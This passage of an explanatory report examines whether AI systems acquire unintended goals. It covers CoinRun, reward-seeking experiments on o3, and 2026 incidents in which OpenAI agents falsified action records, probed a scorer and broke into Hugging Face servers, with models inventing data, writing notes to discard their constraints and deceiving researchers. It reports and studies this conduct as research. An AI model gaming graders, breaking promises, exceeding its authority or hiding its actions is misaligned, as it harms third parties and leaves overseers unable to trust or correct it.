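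Zhou and Ackerman's result is the best evidence so far that a model can rank outcomes coherently without wanting any of them. They did not test people, however. A person who cared ten times as much about one group of lives as another would presumably try harder for the first, but a professional translator might do equally careful work whichever charity received the fee. Zhou and Ackerman also found that models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so the stakes sometimes mattered. They did not test the most advanced models available, and preferences might motivate models in other ways, such as by affecting which tasks they refuse.

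A model's ranking can matter even if it doesn't motivate the model. If a hospital asked a model to choose between patients, a bias in its choices would harm people whether or not the model cared about the result. Whether the model cares matters more for predicting what it will do when nobody has asked it to choose. A model that merely answers questions in a biased way has no reason to look for chances to act on the bias, but one that wanted a particular outcome might.

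### Which people?

Any comparison with human goals also has to allow for how much people vary. In the potion game, people averaged 64 per cent on the surprise test, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Some learned nearly everything and others almost nothing. Each model's standard deviation was between 3 and 12 points. All 50 of Gemini's runs were excellent, so they did not reproduce the variation found in a group of people.

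Different models also tend to have similar preferences and values. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, which they attribute to overlapping training data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which different models' stated values agreed almost perfectly, far more than people's did, although the models often acted differently from the values they stated. If millions of people ask a few similar models what to aim for, the goals suggested to them may be much less varied than the ones they would have chosen for themselves, even if a person might have made each suggestion.

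One proposed remedy is to have a model play many different people. Mazeika and colleagues gave a language model profiles based on American census data and asked it to vote as a citizens' assembly. They then trained a smaller model on the votes, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. This shows that training can change a model's preferences, but not that the new preferences match those of American citizens, since no citizen voted. Khan and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that they do. They prompted models to answer as people from 15 countries would, and compared the answers with real surveys. Even with prompts optimised by a program, the models' answers differed from people's answers, on average, nearly twice as much as the answers of people in different countries differed from each other.

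A model can differ from the human average and still resemble some people, because most people differ from the average too. Molinaro and colleagues therefore also measured how far each run of a model was from the most similar person in the potion game. All five models were significantly further from their nearest person than people were from theirs, including Gemini, which had come very close to the human averages for ease and repetition.

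## Training experiments in which systems acquired goals their designers did not intend

The alchemy game could not show where a machine's goal comes from. To find out, researchers have to control the training. They can train several copies of a system with one thing changed between them, or compare copies saved at different stages of a single training run. If the copies differ only in their training, the training caused any difference in their behaviour.

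The two best-known cases involved simple computer games and are now mostly of historical interest. The designers chose the wrong score in one, and in the other the agent learned to pursue something other than the score, even though the score was right.

### A boat that never finished the race

In 2016, OpenAI was training agents to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the team had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

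The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

The agent failed as a racer, but that explains very little of what it did. Its circles were too well timed for a boat that had learned nothing. If we suppose that it was after points, we can explain why it stayed in the lagoon, timed its circles and ignored the fire. The goal it pursued seems to have matched the training signal, and the signal was at fault, which makes this a case of misspecification. But a well-drilled habit of circling in that lagoon would have looked the same. Removing the three targets and watching whether the trained boat looked for others could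 have helped distinguish a goal from a habit, but Clark and Amodei don't describe such a test.

DeepMind (2020) used the boat to illustrate a risk of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a larger objective. Shaping makes learning easier, since an agent rewarded only for finishing may rarely receive any reward. However, it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward.

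One kind of reward shaping prevents a system from gaining reward by going in circles. The designer gives every position a number, called its potential, and rewards each move with the potential of the new position minus that of the old one. Suppose the potential is the distance along the course, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. A boat that moves from the 100-metre mark to the 150-metre mark gains 50 points, and it loses them if it goes back. A full circle therefore earns 50 − 50 = 0 points, however often the boat repeats it. In the real game, the boat earned the points for three targets on every circle and lost none.

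Clark and Amodei suggested having agents imitate human players, or giving them a little human feedback, which might have stopped the circling. They also suggested training an agent on many similar games, so that it could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. But they warned that an agent trained on many racing games with small penalties for leaving the road might wrongly infer that leaving the road never matters much.

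### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned the wrong goal even though its score was correct. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores, so the agent had no other source of points to exploit. But in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so collecting the coin and reaching the end always earned the same score, just as taking toys to the box and taking them to the door did for the tidying robot. In a follow-up named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), training used 100,000 levels generated by a program and lasted for 200 million time steps.

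After training, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent often missed the coin and continued to the end of the level. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin in the middle, their agent usually ignored it too.

The agent kept most of its skill. It could still cross a level full of hazards, but it went to the wrong place. Researchers therefore call this goal misgeneralisation and not simply a breakdown in unfamiliar conditions. The exact goal is less certain. The agent may have been trying to reach the end of the level, or it may only have learned to run right and jump over whatever was in the way. Both goals would produce the same behaviour unless the way to the end led left.

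The agent may also have cared slightly about coins. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the moved coin less often than a baseline did. But *CoinRun* questions whether such a small advantage means much, because its own standard agent's advantage of 3.63 per cent could have come from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

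To test what caused the wrong goal, the researchers trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place. The more often it did, the less often the agents ran past the coin. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coins over the last 20 per cent of the level was enough to make agents go for coins anywhere, including in the first 80 per cent, where they had never seen one. Since the researchers changed only where the coins were, we can be confident that the coin's fixed position had produced the wrong goal.

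*CoinRun* tried a different remedy, in which the agent kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved but received no information about reward there. The paper counts the result as correct generalisation. So a designer may not need to score an agent in every situation, but the agent does need some experience of levels where the coin is not at the end.

### Seeking the grader's approval

Companies train language models on much more varied tasks, but success in all of them comes with a high score from the grader, the automated process that evaluates the model's answers. A model could learn to aim for high scores, much as the CoinRun agent learned to aim for the end of the level. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model would behave exactly like one that wanted to do its job.

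In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish reward-seeking models from others. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for signs of misalignment. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can cheat without seeking reward. For example, it might skip difficult tests in its code out of a narrow habit, without representing reward at all. A reward-seeker may also behave very well as long as good behaviour is rewarded.

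Researchers studied copies of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI had saved the copies at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Some copies reasoned openly about graders. In one test, a copy saved late in the run received a request for a random odd number, along with an apparently stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. It reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

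Planting hints of this kind does not reliably measure reward-seeking, because a capable model may recognise the test. A longer account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes how GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users would like. The model may have preferred to serve users, or it may have worked out which answer its testers wanted.

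Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. For each belief, they had a language model write roughly 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented the belief as fact. For example, the documents might report that OpenAI's graders give higher scores to a certain style of Python code. The researchers checked that the documents described what the graders reward and not how AI models respond, because otherwise a model might have imitated the response.

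A model's response to a single new belief turned out to be an ambiguous sign of its goal. In an early trial, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leaders. When it read that EU law required a certain style of code, it inferred that the leaders must support EU law and adopted the style. Likewise, a model that learns what the grader likes may infer that users like the same thing, and change its code to please the users.

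To rule this out, the researchers set the grader against somebody else. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer loops that add the items one at a time. They trained another copy on documents in which the preferences were the other way round. Then they gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

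grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops) − (share of comprehensions when users want them and the grader wants loops)

In a perfectly clear case, the gap would distinguish three sorts of model:

| What decides the model's style | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Users want comprehensions, grader wants loops | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
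| A habit of writing comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | 0 |
| What users want | Loops | Comprehensions | −100 points |
| What the grader rewards | Comprehensions | Loops | +100 points |

A fixed habit would appear in both copies, so it can't produce a gap between them. A gap appears only if the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader and the users. The experiment therefore tests for the adjustment that the thin definition requires of a goal, because a model that wants the grader's approval changes its style when the grader's taste changes. The boat race and the basic CoinRun test could not show this adjustment because the researchers did not change what the agents believed about how to earn points.

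### Did o3 come to want approval?

The researchers compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU regulation in 14 sets of coding tasks. They looked at three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late copies of o3, although the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The gap stayed small when they compared users with OpenAI's leaders or the EU. This suggests that training had made o3 more sensitive to graders in particular rather than more obedient in general.

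To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues tried the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained one version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, but Redwood had also judged that this model had learned cheating less thoroughly.

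Choices of quotation mark are harmless, so the researchers moved on to honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but can't complete its task without the tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The copies of o3 broke their promise at these rates:

| | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Difference |
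|---|---|---|---|
| Early copy | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late copy | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changes near 0 or 100 per cent can look small in percentage points because the rate has little room to move, so the researchers compared odds for the coding styles. The same calculation works here. For the late copy, the odds of breaking the promise were 9 to 91, or about 0.1, when the grader rewarded honesty, and 87 to 13, or about 6.7, when it rewarded finishing. Changing the belief about the grader from the first to the second multiplied the odds by nearly 70 for the late copy and roughly doubled them for the early copy.

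The late copy already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents. Documents saying that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour, while documents saying that the grader rewards honesty changed it a great deal. One explanation is that it already acted as though the grader rewarded finishing. The early copy broke fewer promises after reading either set, probably because both sets discussed honesty at length and made it more prominent.

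The 9 per cent figure is in some ways more worrying than the 87 per cent. Developers who saw only how the late copy behaved under a grader that rewards honesty might have concluded that the model was fairly honest, but it kept its promises only while it believed that honesty earned reward. The result also held in a second honesty test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

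A different goal explains these results better than failure or bad habits do. The late copy could either keep a promise or finish the task, and its choice depended on what it thought the grader wanted. But it is less clear what the goal was. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its values. Their measurement gives the same result in both cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible, and that each carries different risks.

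The study has other limits. The copies of o3 had received no safety training, so they were not the product the public used. They all came from one training run, and the results cover only the tasks the researchers tried. In some of those tasks, the models often failed to recall the new beliefs. The researchers tried to match the documents about the grader with those about other authorities in length, tone and variety, but they can't rule out that some other difference favoured the grader.

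The same paper cites Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents tasks that are easy to cheat on differently from other tasks, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to weaken its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The maze experiment lacked this kind of causal test. The result shows that the model uses its representation of the grader, but not that it wants the grader's approval.

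### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Moving the coin around during training corrected the CoinRun agent's goal. The equivalent for a language model would be to train it on tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. This would not discourage reward-seeking, because training adjusts the model only according to the grader's scores, and on these tasks a reward-seeker scores higher than a model that does what the developers want. Tasks where the grader rewards the intended behaviour don't discourage reward-seeking either, since a reward-seeker behaves as intended on them and gets full marks.

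More varied training may even encourage unintended goals. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and his co-authors want to quantify arguments that people have mostly made in words, and to identify which pressures spread misaligned traits. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

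An invented example, much simpler than any real training run, shows the reasoning. Suppose a model practises several kinds of coding exercise. Each kind has its own trick, which earns full marks on that kind and is useless on the others. A general strategy, working out what the grader rewards and doing that, earns full marks on every kind. At first the model uses the right trick in 10 per cent of its answers, uses the general strategy in 1 per cent, and fails in the other 89 per cent.

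Suppose also that every round of practice doubles the weight of whatever works on that round's exercises, and that failure keeps its original weight. After N rounds, spread evenly over K kinds of exercise, the weights on any one kind are

- failing: 89
- using the trick: 10 × 2^(N/K)
- seeking reward: 1 × 2^N

A trick gains only from practice on its own kind of exercise, while seeking reward gains from every round. With ten rounds of practice in all, the model ends up answering like this:

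| Kinds of exercise | Rounds on each kind | Uses the trick | Seeks reward | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 5 | 22% | 71% | 6% |
| 5 | 2 | 3% | 89% | 8% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% | 90% | 8% |

With one kind of exercise, reward-seeking stays one-tenth as common as the trick however long training lasts, because both grow at the same rate. With five kinds, reward-seeking almost completely replaces the trick. The model succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time in every row of the table, so an observer could not tell from its scores that its strategy had changed.

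If reward-seeking had started at 0.1 per cent, two kinds of exercise would not have been enough, because after ten rounds the trick would have a weight of 320 and reward-seeking 102. With five kinds, the trick would have a weight of 40 and reward-seeking would again be ahead. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a different toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting point.

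These calculations leave out a second general strategy, which is to try to do what the user wants. This strategy also works on every kind of exercise, so variety should favour it over the tricks too. Whether training favours it over reward-seeking then depends partly on the grader's mistakes. Suppose that both strategies double in weight in nine rounds out of ten, but that in the tenth the grader rewards something the user would not want, and only reward-seeking doubles. The weight of reward-seeking relative to the other strategy then grows by a factor of 2 after ten rounds, and by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, after 100. Training with even a fairly accurate grader could therefore produce a model that seeks reward rather than doing what the user wants, if the training went on for long enough and nothing else counteracted the effect.

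In real training, however, working out what a grader rewards takes effort and can go wrong, and practice on one kind of task does not carry over perfectly to others. The o3 results fit the general idea that longer training strengthens reward-seeking, but they do not test the prediction about task variety, because the researchers compared stages of a single run rather than runs with different mixtures of tasks.

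### Training towards the intended goal

Training can also bring a model's behaviour closer to what its makers intended. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older version of Anthropic's Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it on fictional dilemmas in which the model itself could misbehave. Its rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well also helped.

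The most obvious approach, training a model directly on cases like those in the test, worked less well. The model did better on the test but no better in separate audits. It may have learned how to behave in only one recognisable sort of situation, as the CoinRun agent learned what to do in levels with the coin at the end. The result of training on advice is more encouraging, because the training carried over to situations where the model faced the temptation itself, which are quite unlike advising somebody else.

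The near-zero rate comes from one test that used fictional situations, and a model may recognise that they are invented. Other efforts have been less successful, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly.

In 2026, OpenAI reported broad improvements from reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations. OpenAI did not release the details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own and tried to reproduce the result on models that anyone can download. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, the same small model that crossed the mazes, for 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts at every step. The total of 51,200 answers is very small by the standards of a large company.

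The model improved in areas that the training had not covered and on separate tests of alignment. It was also more resistant to prompts that told it to play a harmful character. But Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results from two other models. They suspect that their artificial training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room for improvement. So the effect can occur with data other than OpenAI's, but it may depend heavily on the model and the quality of the examples.

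A model that becomes more truthful when rewarded for truthfulness may have come to value the truth, or it may have learned only that its graders value it. The late copy of o3 would probably have looked much improved after such training, because it rarely broke promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Researchers could check by giving two copies of the improved model opposite beliefs about what graders reward. If both told the truth, the training would have changed more than the model's beliefs about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders, which is a reason to expect some models to fail this check.

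It is also uncertain how long a goal lasts once training has produced it. A model that resists a prompt asking for a harmful character may still change if a company later trains it on thousands of coding tasks with imperfect graders. In the invented example, a strategy that had fallen well behind could overtake its rival after enough rounds in which only that strategy earned a reward. A model that had learned to value honesty might therefore lose that goal during later training, even if nobody trained it to be dishonest.

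## What AI systems have done in testing and in use

In training experiments, researchers decide what a model learns, and a broken promise in a made-up scenario harms nobody. In 2026, OpenAI reported behaviour that nobody had tried to produce in some of its most capable models, and in one case the models broke into another company's computers. These events involved current systems and had real consequences, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody held the other conditions constant and most of the records belong to OpenAI.

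Such behaviour has several possible explanations. A model may have a goal of its own, or it may pursue its assigned task too literally, like Wiener's bottle factory. It may be imitating text from its training or other agents around it. Training on a badly chosen score may also have produced the behaviour. This last explanation describes the behaviour's origin, so it can be true alongside the others. For example, training on a score that rewarded cheating could leave a model with a few bad habits or with a lasting goal of getting high scores.

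### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its employees wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that agents were told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

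Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that for 198 of the 898 tasks, none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. On 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message in a shared internal system, asking for ideas. Other agents found it and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident.

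Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they had obtained it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred that the scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore spent days trying to get round the check they expected. Among other things, they tried to make the programs easier to attack, learn how the scorer worked and falsify the records of what they had done. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, all of which looked like small trials.

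The agents went to Hugging Face in their search for information about the scorer. One of them found login details that people had left exposed online. Others then used previously unknown security flaws to run code on dozens of the company's servers and copy some private data. About 700 agents took part, most of them copies of a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. Around 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. By the time OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, on 20 July, they had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

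### What the agents were after

The agents were persistent, and they often recognised that they were breaking the rule about the specified weakness. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It was still trying to pass, but it disregarded its instructions about how to do so. The agents were not taking their instructions too literally, since that would have meant keeping to the rule.

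METR used an AI model to classify the reasons that agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. It looked at 100 agents that joined around the busiest time, and an agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain credentials or shared computing resources | 66 |
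| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Because another agent gave them the job | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The figures suggest that most of the agents were trying to pass the test. But METR did not check the classifications in detail, and its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

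The agents also followed one another. METR counted 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined in. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. But imitation doesn't explain how the behaviour began, because the agent that left the first message on 8 July was unaware of any other message board, and OpenAI's agents had been improvising similar boards during training since May.

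Some agents refused to follow the others, and a few left when they saw what was going on. The agent that had found the login details and worked out the first attack on Hugging Face objected when another agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It considered this an attempt to manipulate a real person. A human burglar might have similar scruples, but it is hard to attribute both the attack and the objection to one consistent set of values.

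A wish for high marks does not explain all of the agents' behaviour either. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of them thought they had little to lose, because they believed they had already seen the flag in a way that would disqualify them. One such agent, which still had a large budget, reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But agents also shared discoveries freely when this did nothing for their own scores. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it thinks the unauthorised communication began as an extension of that training.

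The evidence for an independent goal is weaker. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles the instrumental convergence that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since agents with different tasks sought the same resources. But they seem to have wanted these resources mainly to pass their tasks. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people rather than from the scorer and automatic security checks. A model that wanted power for its own sake would have had good reason to worry about the people who could switch it off. METR warns that its search could have missed stronger examples.

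OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. The setting strongly affected how the agents pursued their goals, whatever those goals were.

Three changes to the test would help to distinguish the explanations. Researchers could convince the agents that any correct flag would pass, prevent them from seeing one another, or give full marks to an agent that correctly said its task was impossible. The explanations predict different results:

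| What drives the agent | Any correct flag passes | No contact with other agents | Full marks for saying the task is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task, taken too literally | Submits the flag | Still looks for a way to get the flag | Keeps trying to get the flag |
| High marks, sought because of its training | Submits the flag | Still looks for a way to pass | Says so and stops |
| Imitation of other agents | Does what the others do | Seldom leaves its task | Does what the others do |
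| A goal of its own, such as control of more computers | Delays submitting, to keep its access | Still looks for access | Keeps looking for access |

An agent that recognised the experiment might hide what it would otherwise do, so the results would not be conclusive. Outsiders also cannot run the experiment on the model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it. METR was unable to question that model, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions that bear most directly on the agents' goals: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

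### Acemoglu's explanation

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, argues in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026) that models misbehave because of the measures they are trained on, and he thinks people are looking for a more exotic explanation than they need. Companies train models relentlessly on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, the completion of simple tasks and results on standard tests. In his account, a model trained this way learns to game the measures, so it cheats, flatters and gives wrong answers with too much confidence. He notes that Anthropic attributed security breaches by its own models to "recklessness", by which it meant a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

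OpenAI's records support part of this. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. One agent that was asked to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high reward. The reward-seeking experiments with o3 are consistent with these findings.

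Acemoglu also suspects that each new round of training on a narrow measure distorts the rest of the model, though he says nobody can be sure of this. He would prefer simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to a clearly defined field such as legal work. Apollo Research's framework gives some support to confining models in this way, since narrower training should make reward-seeking less likely, but a legal model might still learn tricks for cheating on legal tasks.

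He sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. Even if he is right about the cause, training on a badly designed score can still produce a model that works flexibly towards the wrong thing. OpenAI illustrates its account of the incident with the boat that circled in the lagoon, although these agents, unlike the boat, could leave the game.

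### Six cases that OpenAI disclosed

In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presented six shorter accounts of unexpected behaviour from the previous six months, together with a voluntary procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases. The company had recently acknowledged that it had not told the public about an episode on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

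Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases Involving Deception* describes several of the six cases, all of which came from training or evaluation. One agent had to answer a question and cite an online source. It had calculated the answer with code and had nothing to cite, so it uploaded a file to the public internet to serve as the source, without asking the user. GPT-5.6 Sol told itself during training to invent some missing data. An agent also wrote itself a reminder to conceal information that didn't match.

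Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs the security company Gray Swan AI, told reporters that none of this was surprising. He said that, at the risk of anthropomorphising, one can almost think of the models as knowing they will be graded. If a model's objective is a good evaluation, it makes sense for it to cover up any shortcut it has taken.

This explains the invented data and the hidden mismatch fairly well. The uploaded file may also have a more innocent explanation, that the agent took the request for a source too literally and missed the point of having one. To find out which is right, researchers could use the method Højmark and colleagues used on o3. They could give one copy of the model documents saying that graders reward an honest "I have no source", and another copy documents saying that users want this but graders don't. If the model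 was trying to get high marks, only the first copy would admit that it had no source. If it had merely misunderstood the request, both copies should give similar answers.

In a more difficult case, an unreleased research model added instructions to its own notes telling it to disregard its normal constraints and be "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) highlights a model, probably the same one, that removed its "obligation to be subservient". Of all the examples, this sounds most like a machine with a goal of its own.

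But people have posted many messages online that try to talk chatbots out of their rules, and many of them read like this. A model that had learned from such messages could reproduce one without wanting to be free. It might also have learned that its constraints sometimes kept it from getting a reward. Researchers could compare how often the model writes such notes when a rule blocks its task and when no rule does. If the notes appear equally often, imitation is the more likely explanation, but if they appear mainly when a rule is in the way, the model is probably using them to achieve something. Researchers could also delete the notes and see whether the model behaves differently or finds another way to reach the same result. If it kept finding new ways around its rules even when doing so earned no reward, that would be stronger evidence of a goal than anything it wrote about freedom.

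The disclosures don't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI chose the six cases, and it may have chosen them because they were typical or because they were unusually strange. The wiki episode also shows that agents can do something thousands of times in public before people outside the company hear about it.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says that people expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at carrying out tasks without human help. In late September, the company decided not to release the new model, which led Russell to comment that a perfect match between machines and people is unattainable.

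The reasons became public through newspaper interviews and reports. In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Kanchwala reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within the scope people had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar adds that the model reportedly failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

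In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) says that an agent that both exceeds its task and is dishonest is potentially dangerous. A person can correct an agent that exceeds its task if it reports what it did, and a dishonest agent can do only limited damage if it keeps to its task. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for withholding the model but objects that a private company should not make this decision.

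The two evaluations provide evidence of what the model did, but much less evidence of why. The model might have exceeded its authority because it was overzealous in pursuing the task, and it might have made false reports so that its work would look better to a grader. It could also have done both to serve a goal of its own. Looking at when it overstepped would help distinguish these explanations. If it opened an unauthorised app only when this helped to finish the job, it was probably pursuing the job or the marks for finishing it. If it also did so when the app was useless for the job, there would need to be another explanation.

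Researchers could learn from its lies in the same way, by checking whether it concealed only the mistakes that a grader would punish and whether it became honest when honesty earned higher marks. OpenAI could also run the same two evaluations on copies saved throughout training. If the faults first appeared or grew sharply while the model was practising long tasks for reward, the reward would be the most likely cause. If they were already present when it had learned only to predict text, imitation would be a better explanation.

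GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, had done much better on a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI tried to tempt the model into cheating on hard problems and it cheated in 0.0 per cent of cases. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on METR's investigation, was not encouraged that particular kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to almost none. A company that has just had a very public incident will train against that kind of behaviour, and the model may learn to avoid it without losing whatever caused it. Similarly, the CoinRun agent would have scored perfectly on any test that kept the coin at the end of the level.

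### A warning from research on apes

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) thought researchers were already reading too much into stories like these. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she might have been pointing out water and a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs repeated ones his teachers had just made.

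Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has the same weaknesses. It relies heavily on anecdotes, attributes human traits to machines too readily, and lacks a clear theory of what scheming is. They leave open the possibility that AI systems can scheme, and they recommend more rigorous experiments.

The criticism applies to some of the evidence from 2026. AI models helped to pick out the passages that METR quotes, including the agents' striking talk of a "swarm", honour and sacrifice. The agents may have picked up this language from stories, so it isn't proof of loyalty among machines. ExploitGym also gave the agents strong cues, much as Nim's teachers did. The agents were asked to hack and warned that their methods would be judged, and many were given tasks they couldn't complete.

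There are good replies to these objections, however. Whether agents entered Hugging Face's servers is a factual question, unlike whether Washoe named the swan, which depends on interpretation. For someone who has to protect a server, one well-documented case is enough to prove that the danger exists. Researchers have also begun to run better experiments. Højmark and colleagues compared copies of a model with opposite beliefs, which is the kind of control that the ape studies often lacked. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) ran a public competition, the Misalignment Bounty, to find examples that other people could reproduce. They received 295 submissions in five weeks and gave awards to nine. The competition shows that people can hold anecdotes to a standard, although a submission without an award wasn't necessarily wrong.

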